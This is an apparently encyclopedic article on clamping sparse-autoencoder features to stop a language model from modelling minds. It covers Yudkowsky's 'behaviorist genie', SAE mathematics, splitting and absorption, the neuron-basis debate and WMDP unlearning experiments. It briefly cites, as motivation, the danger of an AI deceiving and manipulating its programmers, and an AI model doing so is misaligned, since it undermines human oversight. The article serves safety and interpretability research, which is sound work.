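# Clamping sparse-autoencoder features to stop a language model from modelling minds

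## Sparse autoencoders, feature clamping and the idea of an AI that does not model minds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of simpler parts, called features. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The internal activity of these models consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, but people can often say what a given feature stands for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on errors in computer code. Clamping a feature means holding it at a fixed value while the model runs. When the researchers clamped the bridge feature at ten times its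 usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Clamping can also lower a feature's activation, so someone might be able to find the features for what a person believes or wants and switch them off. If this worked, the altered model would still write code and answer chemistry questions, but it would no longer model the minds of the people it deals with. Writers on AI safety described this kind of machine years before anyone applied an SAE to a language model.

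### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, set out the idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts. A behaviorist genie is an advanced AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows. It could have a crude model of human behaviour and understand material objects and technology extremely well. The word "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie carries out a series of limited orders from people, while a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. According to Arbital, "behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology and to a time when talk of people's inner mental lives had little scientific prestige.

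Yudkowsky hoped this one restriction would reduce several dangers at once. An AI that models a person in enough detail might create a model that is itself sapient and can be harmed, a problem he calls mindcrime. An AI that understands its programmers well can deceive and manipulate them. Knowledge of minds, including its own, would also help an AI redesign itself to be more capable. The most speculative danger on his list is that an AI might model distant, hostile superintelligences and be influenced by its reasoning about them.

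He claimed only that the restriction would plausibly make the remaining work on AI safety much easier. Most of the theory of safe genies would still be unsolved, as would most of corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction from its operators. He also called the restriction very severe, because an AI that cannot understand people would have difficulty learning what they value.

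The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the idea could wait until researchers ran out of more urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted the safety benefit, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble one way or another. This second objection is strong for a superintelligence but weaker for the narrower goal of making an ordinary chatbot worse at manipulating its users, where a partial reduction might still be worth having.

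Yudkowsky's own requirements for building an AI that does not model minds are demanding. They include a reliable way to detect every time the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected. He imagined two designs that might meet them: a cleanly engineered AI that detects such problems internally and routes them to a safe class of models, or an AI with known algorithms whose makers have carefully limited its abilities. Present language models fit neither description, because their abilities come from training on text and nobody fully understands the algorithms inside them. SAEs are attractive because they offer a candidate for the missing detector, a feature that is active when the model represents somebody's belief.

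### Mind-modelling and the false-belief test

Mind-modelling, which psychologists call theory of mind, means representing what an agent believes, wants, knows or intends. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to attribute mental states, which nobody can observe directly, to oneself and others. In one of the paper's test stories, Tom drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia moves the keys to a desk drawer to tidy up. The reader has to say where Tom will look first. The right answer is the bowl, and reaching it requires distinguishing where the keys are from where Tom thinks they are.

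They pair such stories with controls that have a similar structure but involve no minds. In one control, a transit agency has moved a bus to a later departure, but the old paper schedules are still in circulation, and the question is what the printed schedule shows. Here too the reader has to separate an outdated record from the facts. A clamp that removed only mind-modelling would make the model get the question about Tom wrong without changing its answer about the bus.

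Psychologists devised the false-belief task in the early 1980s to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts the age at four to six. The review also describes a variant in which the protagonist looks at a transparent bag, sees what is in it and so has no false belief. Language models often get this version wrong, but many of the errors disappear when the story spells out what transparency implies. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it misses that implication. A lower score after clamping is thus weak evidence on its own that the model has stopped representing beliefs.

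False beliefs are also only part of mind-modelling. A ban on it would have to cover all seven categories that Tsvilodub and colleagues use: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and the understanding of non-literal communication such as irony.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a model's state

A language model processes text in short pieces, called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a state, a vector **h** of perhaps several thousand numbers, from which the later layers compute the model's next word. An SAE takes this state from one layer and does two things to it. In the notation of Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, with slight simplification, the first step is the encoder:

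f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and the function σ turns negative or weak results into zero. The output f is a long list of activations, one per feature, which measure how strongly each feature is present. Then the decoder rebuilds the state from the features:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature adds to the state when it is active. The rebuilt state ĥ never matches the original exactly, so the full equation has a remainder:

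h = ĥ + ε

This remainder ε is the reconstruction error. Training the SAE minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on active features, weighted by a coefficient λ. Muhamed and colleagues write the penalty as a count of the active features. Templeton and colleagues instead add up the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

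The resulting dictionary is very large, but only a small share of its features are active on any one token. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's state. The rest of the variance, up to 35%, is in ε. No feature accounts for it, so clamping features cannot change it.

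An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts to find. People or other language models then name the features by inspecting the text that activates them, and these names can be misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined features selected by comparing reasoning-style text with ordinary text, and found that most responded to words and phrases common in reasoning-style text. A search for belief features that compared stories about beliefs with other stories could easily fail in the same way and return features for the word "thinks".

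Some features represent states of mind, and some of them influence what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features that made "sad" a likelier next word than "happy". They set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured the change. The two features with the largest effects were one that is active when someone expresses a need to be alone and one that is active on expressions of sadness and grief. The sadness feature was active at "John feels", although the sentence never mentions sadness, so the model had inferred a mood and an identifiable feature represented part of that inference. Ranking the features by how active they were was less useful. After the researchers set aside features tied to the start of the text, second and third place went to features for the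 "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". The experiment covers one sentence and one pair of words, so it shows that such features can matter but not how much of the model's understanding of John would be lost without them.

### What a clamp does to the state

To clamp a set of features S, one runs the encoder, replaces each chosen activation f_i with a fixed value c_i, runs the decoder, and adds the error ε back unchanged. The bias and all the other features cancel out, which leaves a short formula, with d_i for the decoder direction of feature i:

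h′ = h + Σ (c_i − f_i) d_i, summed over the features i in S

The later layers then use h′ instead of h. Adding ε back preserves everything the SAE failed to capture, which keeps the rest of the model working but also preserves any part of the unwanted concept that the SAE missed.

Clamping differs from plain steering, which adds the same vector to the model's state regardless of how active the feature was. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a toolkit of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, writes steering as h′ = h + αd, where h is the state, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. With α = −2, steering cancels a feature with an activation of 2, but it pushes the state below zero along d if the feature was inactive. Clamping an inactive feature to zero leaves the state unchanged. Some methods also add a gate, which tests whether an input concerns the unwanted concept and applies the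 clamp only if it does.

Unlike a clamp, a feature penalty acts during training. It adds a term such as μ Σ f_i to the loss, summed over the unwanted features, so that training adjusts the model's weights until those features activate less. Anyone who controls the software can remove a clamp, which leaves the weights unchanged, but a penalty can't be removed this way because its effect is in the weights. However, the SAE measures the concept only along the directions it already has, so training may lower the measurement by moving the concept to other directions.

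A small example with two numbers in place of thousands makes the effect of a clamp visible. Let feature 1, "this person is mistaken", have the decoder direction d₁ = (1, 0), and let feature 2, "this person is searching for something", have d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). On the story of Tom's keys their activations are 2 and 1. The error is (0.1, 0.3) and the bias is zero, so

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.3) = (2.7, 1.1)

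| Value of feature 1 | Resulting state | Amount along d₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no clamp) | (2.7, 1.1) | 2.7 |
| 0 | (0.7, 1.1) | 0.7 |
| −5 | (−4.3, 1.1) | −4.3 |

Zeroing feature 1 leaves 0.7 along its direction, d₁, of which 0.6 comes from feature 2 and 0.1 from the error. This remainder carries information about the concept only if it varies with the concept. Suppose the first number of the error is 0.1 when Tom is mistaken and −0.1 when he is not, with feature 2 the same in both cases. After the clamp the two states are (0.7, 1.1) and (0.5, 1.1), which a simple classifier can still distinguish. An engineer could instead delete everything along d₁, which gives (0, 1.1) in both cases. But that also removes the 0.6 that feature 2 contributes along d₁, which may make the model worse at representing searching.

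Clamping feature 1 to −5 puts the model in a state that no ordinary text can produce, because σ never returns a negative number. The later layers receive an input unlike those in training, and only experiments can show how they respond. When Templeton and colleagues gave a model a program with a bug and clamped the code-error feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that the program would have had without the bug. By analogy, a strongly negative "mistaken" feature might lead the model to write that Tom goes straight to the drawer. The model would still be modelling Tom's mind, but its statement would be false.

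### Tests of clean removal

Removal is clean when the model can no longer use the concept, nobody can recover it, and the model's other abilities are intact. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from research on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Experiments use a forget set, text representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, text representing what it should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. Muhamed and colleagues judge methods by how much a model forgets, how well it keeps its general usefulness, and how well the forgetting holds up when an attacker trains the model again.

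The most obvious difficulty with clamping mind-modelling is coverage. The clamp has to work on all seven categories, in stories, negotiations and ordinary conversation, including when a text implies a belief without stating it. A dictionary may have no single feature for a case and instead represent it with a combination of features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. One broad concept can also split into many narrow features, and a general feature can stay inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers.

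Side effects need separate tests, both on tasks similar to the forbidden one and on unrelated tasks. A model that fails on both Tom's keys and the bus schedule has probably lost the ability to track changes, which a chemistry test would not reveal.

A recoverable remainder can exist even when the model's answers are wrong. Researchers look for one by training a probe, a separate classifier that reads a concept from the model's internal state, or by rewording the questions until the old ability shows. If the later layers needed at least 1 along d₁ to respond, a test of behaviour would find no sign of the concept in the toy state with its 0.7, but a probe could still detect it.

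Finally, the clamp's effect may not persist if a developer trains the model further. Training it for customer service, for instance, rewards it for anticipating what customers want, which will tend to strengthen a route around the clamp if one exists.

### The experiment that nobody has published

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that clamps a full set of mind-modelling features in an SAE and then tests whether the language model can still model minds. Several studies come close.

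The nearest study is by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who zeroed individual units, the raw numbers in a model's layers, rather than SAE features. In each of 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, they found the units whose activity differed most between mind-related stories and controls, and set at most the top 1% to zero. Accuracy fell on theory-of-mind tasks, by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, and also on tasks about implied meaning, such as irony. Tests of grammar and basic inference showed no credible decline.

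Two details make the result a weaker example of clean removal. Zeroing an equal number of the least responsive units also hurt performance, and the two interventions differed by only 0.06 on theory-of-mind tasks, which suggests that much of the damage came from zeroing units of any kind. In the models the researchers checked, tracking objects through a story also suffered about as much as theory of mind. The units they found may support a general ability to keep track of information, on which reasoning about minds depends.

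*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights significantly shifts its theory-of-mind performance. The same changes impaired the model's understanding of language, apparently because they disturbed how it encodes word positions.

Other researchers have instead tried to improve models' ability to reason about minds. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the small model Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 short scenarios and raised its accuracy in attributing beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, trained the early layers of two models to represent beliefs, desires and intentions more accurately, and the models then negotiated and persuaded better. These results show that interventions on internal states can change this ability, but not that they can remove it.

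Stopping a model from modelling minds is easy to confuse with stopping it from claiming consciousness or emotions of its own, which safety training discourages. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) describes removing the internal direction behind a model's refusals. This shifted the model's attributions of mind towards human levels, but its theory of mind proved separable from its attributions of mind to itself. A developer could therefore stop a model from talking about its own feelings without affecting its ability to work out a user's beliefs.

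## Evidence from the dictionaries: how one concept is spread over many features

An engineer who wants to clamp mind-modelling first needs a list of features to clamp. Searching an SAE's dictionary for features whose names mention beliefs, desires or intentions can miss much of the concept, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and doesn't require a human concept to stay in one feature. Researchers distinguish four ways in which concepts and features fail to match one to one, called splitting, absorption, hedging and composition, and each affects a clamp differently.

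### Splitting

Feature splitting divides a concept that a single feature could have represented among several narrower features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the example of a mathematics feature that splits into algebra, geometry and others. A belief feature might similarly split into narrower ones, such as beliefs about where objects are, political opinions and suspicions about a rival. Each fragment is easy to name, so splitting does little harm to someone who is only browsing the dictionary. But an engineer building a clamp has to find every fragment, and a larger dictionary usually has more of them.

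Researchers measure splitting by counting the features needed to pick out a concept's examples. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this by treating a concept as a set of examples. A feature detects the concept if it is active on all of them, and separates it if it is also inactive on everything else. A clamped feature must detect the concept to cover all of it, and must separate it to avoid side effects. They prove that one feature of a standard SAE can separate a concept only if a flat boundary in the space of model states divides the concept's examples from all other states.

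Where no such boundary exists, a combination of features may still work if all of them are active together on the concept's examples and on nothing else. But even a combination fails if a state that is not an example lies between states that are. Zhang and colleagues expect this difficulty especially where one concept is a special case of another, as false belief is a special case of belief. An ordinary clamp also acts on each listed feature separately, so it would need a gate to act only when several features are active together.

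### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature's name fits every text that activates it. The missed cases show up only when someone looks for texts that should activate the feature but don't.

The best-known demonstration is a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues of features for the first letter of a word. As Jin and colleagues recount, a "starts with S" feature may be inactive on "short" and "small" because features for those particular words also carry the information about the letter. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in hundreds of SAEs. First letters are convenient to study because anyone can check the right answer. An experimenter trains a probe to read the letter from the model's state,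 then looks for words on which the probe detects an S but the S feature is inactive. Beliefs are harder to test because somebody would have to label the texts that imply a belief, and the test would reveal absorption only in the kinds of text they had thought to label.

A made-up example shows how absorption follows from the training objective. Suppose "someone holds a belief" applies to 10% of tokens, and its special case "someone holds a false belief" to 4%. Let **b** and **m** be perpendicular unit vectors, with **b** the direction for belief and **m** the direction for being mistaken. The model's state then contains **b** on the 6% of tokens with a true belief and **b** + **m** on the 4% with a false one.

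Two dictionaries can reconstruct these states equally well. The first has separate features for **b** and **m**, and both are active on false beliefs. In the second, the general feature has direction **b** but is active only on true beliefs, while the specific feature has direction **b** + **m** and is the only one of the two active on false beliefs.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
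| General feature is active on | 10% of tokens | 6% of tokens |
| Specific feature is active on | 4% of tokens | 4% of tokens |
| Active features per token | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Summed activations per token | 0.14 | 0.117 |
| Share of belief tokens missed by a clamp on the general feature | 0% | 40% |

Absorption lowers the training penalty whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their activations. In the second case, this is because the combined vector **b** + **m** has length 1.41, less than the total activation of 2 that separate features need. Jin and colleagues prove the general result for both kinds of penalty. Training an SAE longer or more carefully therefore would not remove absorption, since the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss.

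In this example, the 40% that the clamp misses are the false beliefs. A model with its general belief feature clamped to zero could still predict that Tom will look for his keys in the bowl. The engineer could also clamp the specific feature, which is harmless here because false belief is also unwanted. In other cases, the model needs the specific feature for something else. If a feature for courtroom testimony had absorbed "the witness believes", clamping it would also make the model worse at processing testimony.

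### Concepts that occur together

Absorption involves a concept and its special case, but SAEs can also have trouble with concepts that merely occur together, as beliefs, desires and emotions usually do in a story about people. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealised model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They prove that even the best possible SAE generally fails to recover the true concepts unless these are extremely sparse, meaning that two of them are almost never present together.

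In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two share a dimension in opposite directions. The model's state contains only the difference between those two, 0.2. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept appears weaker than the weakest, and the third is missing. Clamping the third feature would do nothing. The SAE is only partly responsible for this loss, because the model's later layers also receive only the difference.

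Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too narrow to give correlated concepts a feature each. Suppose there is room for only one feature, which has an activation of 1 whenever somebody has a belief. Half of these tokens also involve a desire, with direction **w**. If the feature has direction **b**, the squared error is 0 on half the tokens and 1 on the other half, an average of 0.5. If it has direction **b** + 0.5**w**, the error is 0.25 on every token. Training therefore mixes some desire into the belief feature. Clamping the feature to zero then removes only half of the desire from the tokens that involve one, and leaves a negative amount of desire, −0.5**w**, on the tokens that don't.

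Training a wider dictionary is a test for hedging. If the belief feature loses its desire component once desire has its own feature, the two were mixed because the smaller dictionary had too few features. But a wider dictionary also creates more opportunity for splitting and absorption, so choosing the right size does not solve the whole problem.

In composition, training fuses two concepts into one feature because they often occur together. A dictionary might have a feature for "customer who wants a refund" instead of separate features for customers and for wanting something. As with absorption, fusing them means that fewer features need to activate. Banning the fused feature removes the concept of the customer as well as the want, but the want remains if the feature is not banned. A fused feature's direction overlaps with those of its parts, so researchers look for pairs of features with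 high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. OrtSAE, an SAE design that Jin and colleagues compare with their own, penalises this similarity during training.

Several groups have used SAEs to remove concepts from image generators. When concepts share features, removing one concept visibly damages others. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used SAeUron, an existing SAE method, to remove the combination "dogs in cartoon style". This also degraded the model's pictures of flowers in cartoon style. A clamp on a character's intention to deceive could similarly affect other intentions, or the model's other information about deception.

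### Names and causal effects

Even a complete search by name depends on the names being right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the study of reasoning features mentioned in the previous section, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The researchers took the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into text without any reasoning. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote paraphrases that kept the reasoning but made the feature much less active, and no feature passed all the tests.

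The paraphrases matter most for a clamp, which cannot remove anything through a feature that is already inactive. The paper offers a mathematical explanation. It models the state during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part of strength b that varies across n dimensions with the way the reasoning is expressed. If λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the share of the varying part that the features recover is on average at most

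2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / 2b

and φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. With λ/b = 0.2, the limit is 48% for 100 dimensions and 0.3% for 900. The fixed cue is much easier to retain. Belief may have the same structure, since "thinks" is a fixed cue while a story can imply a belief in countless ways. Whatever the features fail to recover remains in the reconstruction error.

A feature's label can also accurately describe when the feature is active without predicting what steering it will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the feature was increased to high strength, the disclaimers disappeared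 completely, although the label suggested they would become more common. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In a Gemma model, steering a similar feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

Their experiment with several features at once gives more reason to worry about banning a long list of features. They chose three features of the Qwen model, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder at the cosmos. When they subtracted any one of them, the model could still write a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. When they subtracted all three at the same strength, it produced sentence frames filled with placeholder text.

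The joint change was also larger, so they compared it with random changes of the same size. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers after joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 after random changes, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage. Testing the features on a list one at a time therefore does not guarantee that suppressing them all together is safe. Still, these interventions were extreme, because the joint push was about 60% as long as the model's average state and steering applied it at every token, even where the features were inactive. Clamping the features to zero would usually change the state much less.

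### Dictionaries from different random seeds

A list of banned features is also specific to one SAE. Training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026), Li tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its nearest equivalent in another SAE. The test used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors.

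Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li matched each sampled feature by direction to one feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed the two features of each pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

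The share of pairs that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so matched features have something in common. But in two of the three settings, most removals did not carry over to the second SAE. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368 respectively passed with their partners in all four other SAEs.

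Splitting might explain the failures, if several features in the second SAE together do what one feature does in the first. To check, Li replaced the partner with a fitted combination of all the second SAE's features. In the most favourable setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs whose features matched weakly, the combination almost never passed.

The study concerns images and removes one feature at a time. Clamping a whole set of features might be more stable. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces, the spaces spanned by groups of directions, recurred across seeds but single features did not. An engineer could train several SAEs on the same language model, list the mind-modelling features in each, and check whether clamping each list changes the model in the same way.

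### Dictionaries designed to keep concepts together

Several new SAE designs are meant to prevent these problems during training. Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the model's state without the features outside it. If a small inner group contains the general belief feature but not the specific one for false belief, it will reconstruct false-belief tokens badly whenever the general feature is inactive on them. Training therefore discourages absorption. According to Jin and colleagues, the design reduces splitting and absorption but reconstructs the state less accurately, which leaves more of it that a clamp can't change. The inner group is also a narrow dictionary, and hedging occurs when a dictionary is narrow.

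*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns specific features to general parent features and lets a child be active only when its parent is. A false belief would then always activate the general belief feature. Setting the parent to zero before applying this rule would also switch off every feature below it, which is close to what banning a general concept requires.

Genuine families of features are hard to find. Earlier work treated one feature as the parent of another if the first was active whenever the second was. By that criterion, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues also require both features to point towards the child concept's true direction, which they estimate with a probe. Their SAEs found substantially more coherent families than other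 designs and did about as well or better on splitting, absorption and composition.

Jin and colleagues keep the dictionary's structure and add a penalty, called consistency regularisation, computed over a batch of tokens. For each feature, they find the other feature with the most similar direction, measure how strongly the two are active across the batch, and multiply the result by the square of their cosine similarity. In the belief example, the separate features are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. With absorption, the directions **b** and **b** + **m** have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the penalty is positive and works against the saving that favoured absorption.

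The proof that this favours separate features requires the general concept to be much stronger overall than what the specific one adds. That condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the researchers examined. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

A more direct solution is to use labels to train the SAE to keep each concept in one feature. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this for an image generator in *SAEmnesia*. They assigned each labelled concept to one feature and trained that feature to be strongly active whenever the concept was present. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles, their method removed objects 9.22% better than SAeUron, which uses an SAE trained without labels. When they removed nine objects one after another, its accuracy advantage was 28.4%. The method also needed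 96.67% less searching for good settings, because each concept had only one feature to adjust.

Kim and colleagues argue that assigning one feature to each concept can be too restrictive when concepts are compound or closely related. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the pattern of activations to be similar for examples of the same concept and different for examples of other concepts. "Dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" count as different concepts in this training, although they share a style. SAEParate outperformed earlier methods on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, and its advantage was largest where the concept to remove and the concepts to keep were most alike.

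These supervised methods come closest to fixing an incomplete list, but they depend on labels. Labelling takes almost no work for image generators, because the prompt for a picture of a dog already contains the word "dog". Writers seldom state that a character holds a false belief, so people would have to label enough varied examples to cover the concept. Any gap in the labels would also carry over to the resulting feature. If all the labelled stories were about misplaced objects, the feature might represent misplaced objects and miss a customer's mistaken belief about a contract.

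### The return to neurons

Since late 2026, some researchers have argued that a language model's own neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. A neuron is a hidden unit in one of the model's layers, and it adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's state. The standard view, which Anthropic (2023) set out in an early paper on SAEs, was that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs and so are poor units for human understanding. The usual example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

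In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, and that a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings are mostly offshoots of one central meaning. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

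Other work supports parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, concluded that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

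Sceptics question both the definition and the scale. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The definition matters a great deal. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the early model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools account for some of that increase, but the standards also differ.

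inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

If Cammarata is broadly right, a clamp on neurons would avoid several of the problems above. Neurons are part of the model, so they do not depend on an SAE's random seed, and no separate sparsity objective encourages one to absorb another. The neurons in a layer also account for everything they jointly add to the state, so there is no reconstruction error. They seem practical to work with, too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, without a dictionary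 or labelled examples.

Using neurons instead of features would not gather mind-modelling into one place either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Some neurons also contribute to several facts. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel, so switching it off to remove one fact would weaken the other.

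For social concepts, the list could be very long. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says that neurons tracking a feeling or social cue are among the most common found so far. One responds to the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Banning every such neuron might remove a substantial part of the network, and the list could still be incomplete. Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that neurons with innocent meanings might represent something different in combination. In the same way, a model could represent what Tom believes through neurons for bowls, keys and earlier events, and a search for beliefs would find none of them.

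## Unlearning experiments that clamp features while the model runs

Because of splitting and absorption, an engineer's list of features to clamp is imperfect, but it may still be good enough. Testing this requires clamping the features and measuring what the model loses. Researchers have done this mainly for hazardous knowledge, because they can measure the loss with an exam that has known right answers. Clamping looked unpromising in 2024, but by 2026 researchers reported nearly perfect scores for some methods that grew out of it. Most of that improvement came from recognising the unwanted topic more reliably.

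### The WMDP-Bio test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful to someone building a weapon. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as bioterrorism, viral vectors and pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The benchmark also includes dangerous biology texts as a forget set and safe ones as a retain set, although many researchers use Wikipedia articles as the retain set instead. To measure side effects, they usually test the model on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

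Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right. To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, presented the options of each question in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model always got right. Gemma-2B, a small chat model from Google, answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the ordinary test but only 172 in every order. Muhamed and colleagues report that its successor, Gemma-2-2B, answered 522 correctly in every order.

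The filter doesn't exclude questions that the model can guess from the wording of the options. The longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, and "All of the above" is usually correct where it appears. When Farrell and colleagues removed the question and showed Gemma-2B only the options, it still chose the correct one in every ordering for 39 of its 172 questions. If a false-belief test had similar clues, the model could pass without representing anyone's belief, so a successful clamp would look like a failure.

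### RMU, the main rival

The team that built WMDP also proposed a method for passing it, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes some of the model's weights to minimise a loss with two terms, which in simplified form is

L = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

x_f is text from the forget set, x_r is text from the retain set, and h is the state at a chosen layer of the model being trained. h₀ is the same layer's state in a frozen copy of the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are numbers the experimenter chooses. The first term pushes h towards the same random vector whenever the model reads dangerous biology. The second term keeps h close to h₀ on text from the retain set.

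Farrell and colleagues found that RMU greatly lowered Gemma-2B's score on WMDP-Bio with little damage elsewhere. The retrained model also chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. Losing knowledge of biology would not by itself make a model favor one letter, so some of the drop probably reflects a disruption in how the model answers. RMU also doesn't show an engineer what changed in a readable form, whereas a clamp comes with a list of named features.

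### The first clamping experiments

Farrell and colleagues discarded every feature that was active on more than about 1% of the tokens in the retain set. From the rest, they chose the features that were active most often in the forget set. During the test, they clamped a chosen feature to a fixed negative value only at tokens where it was active.

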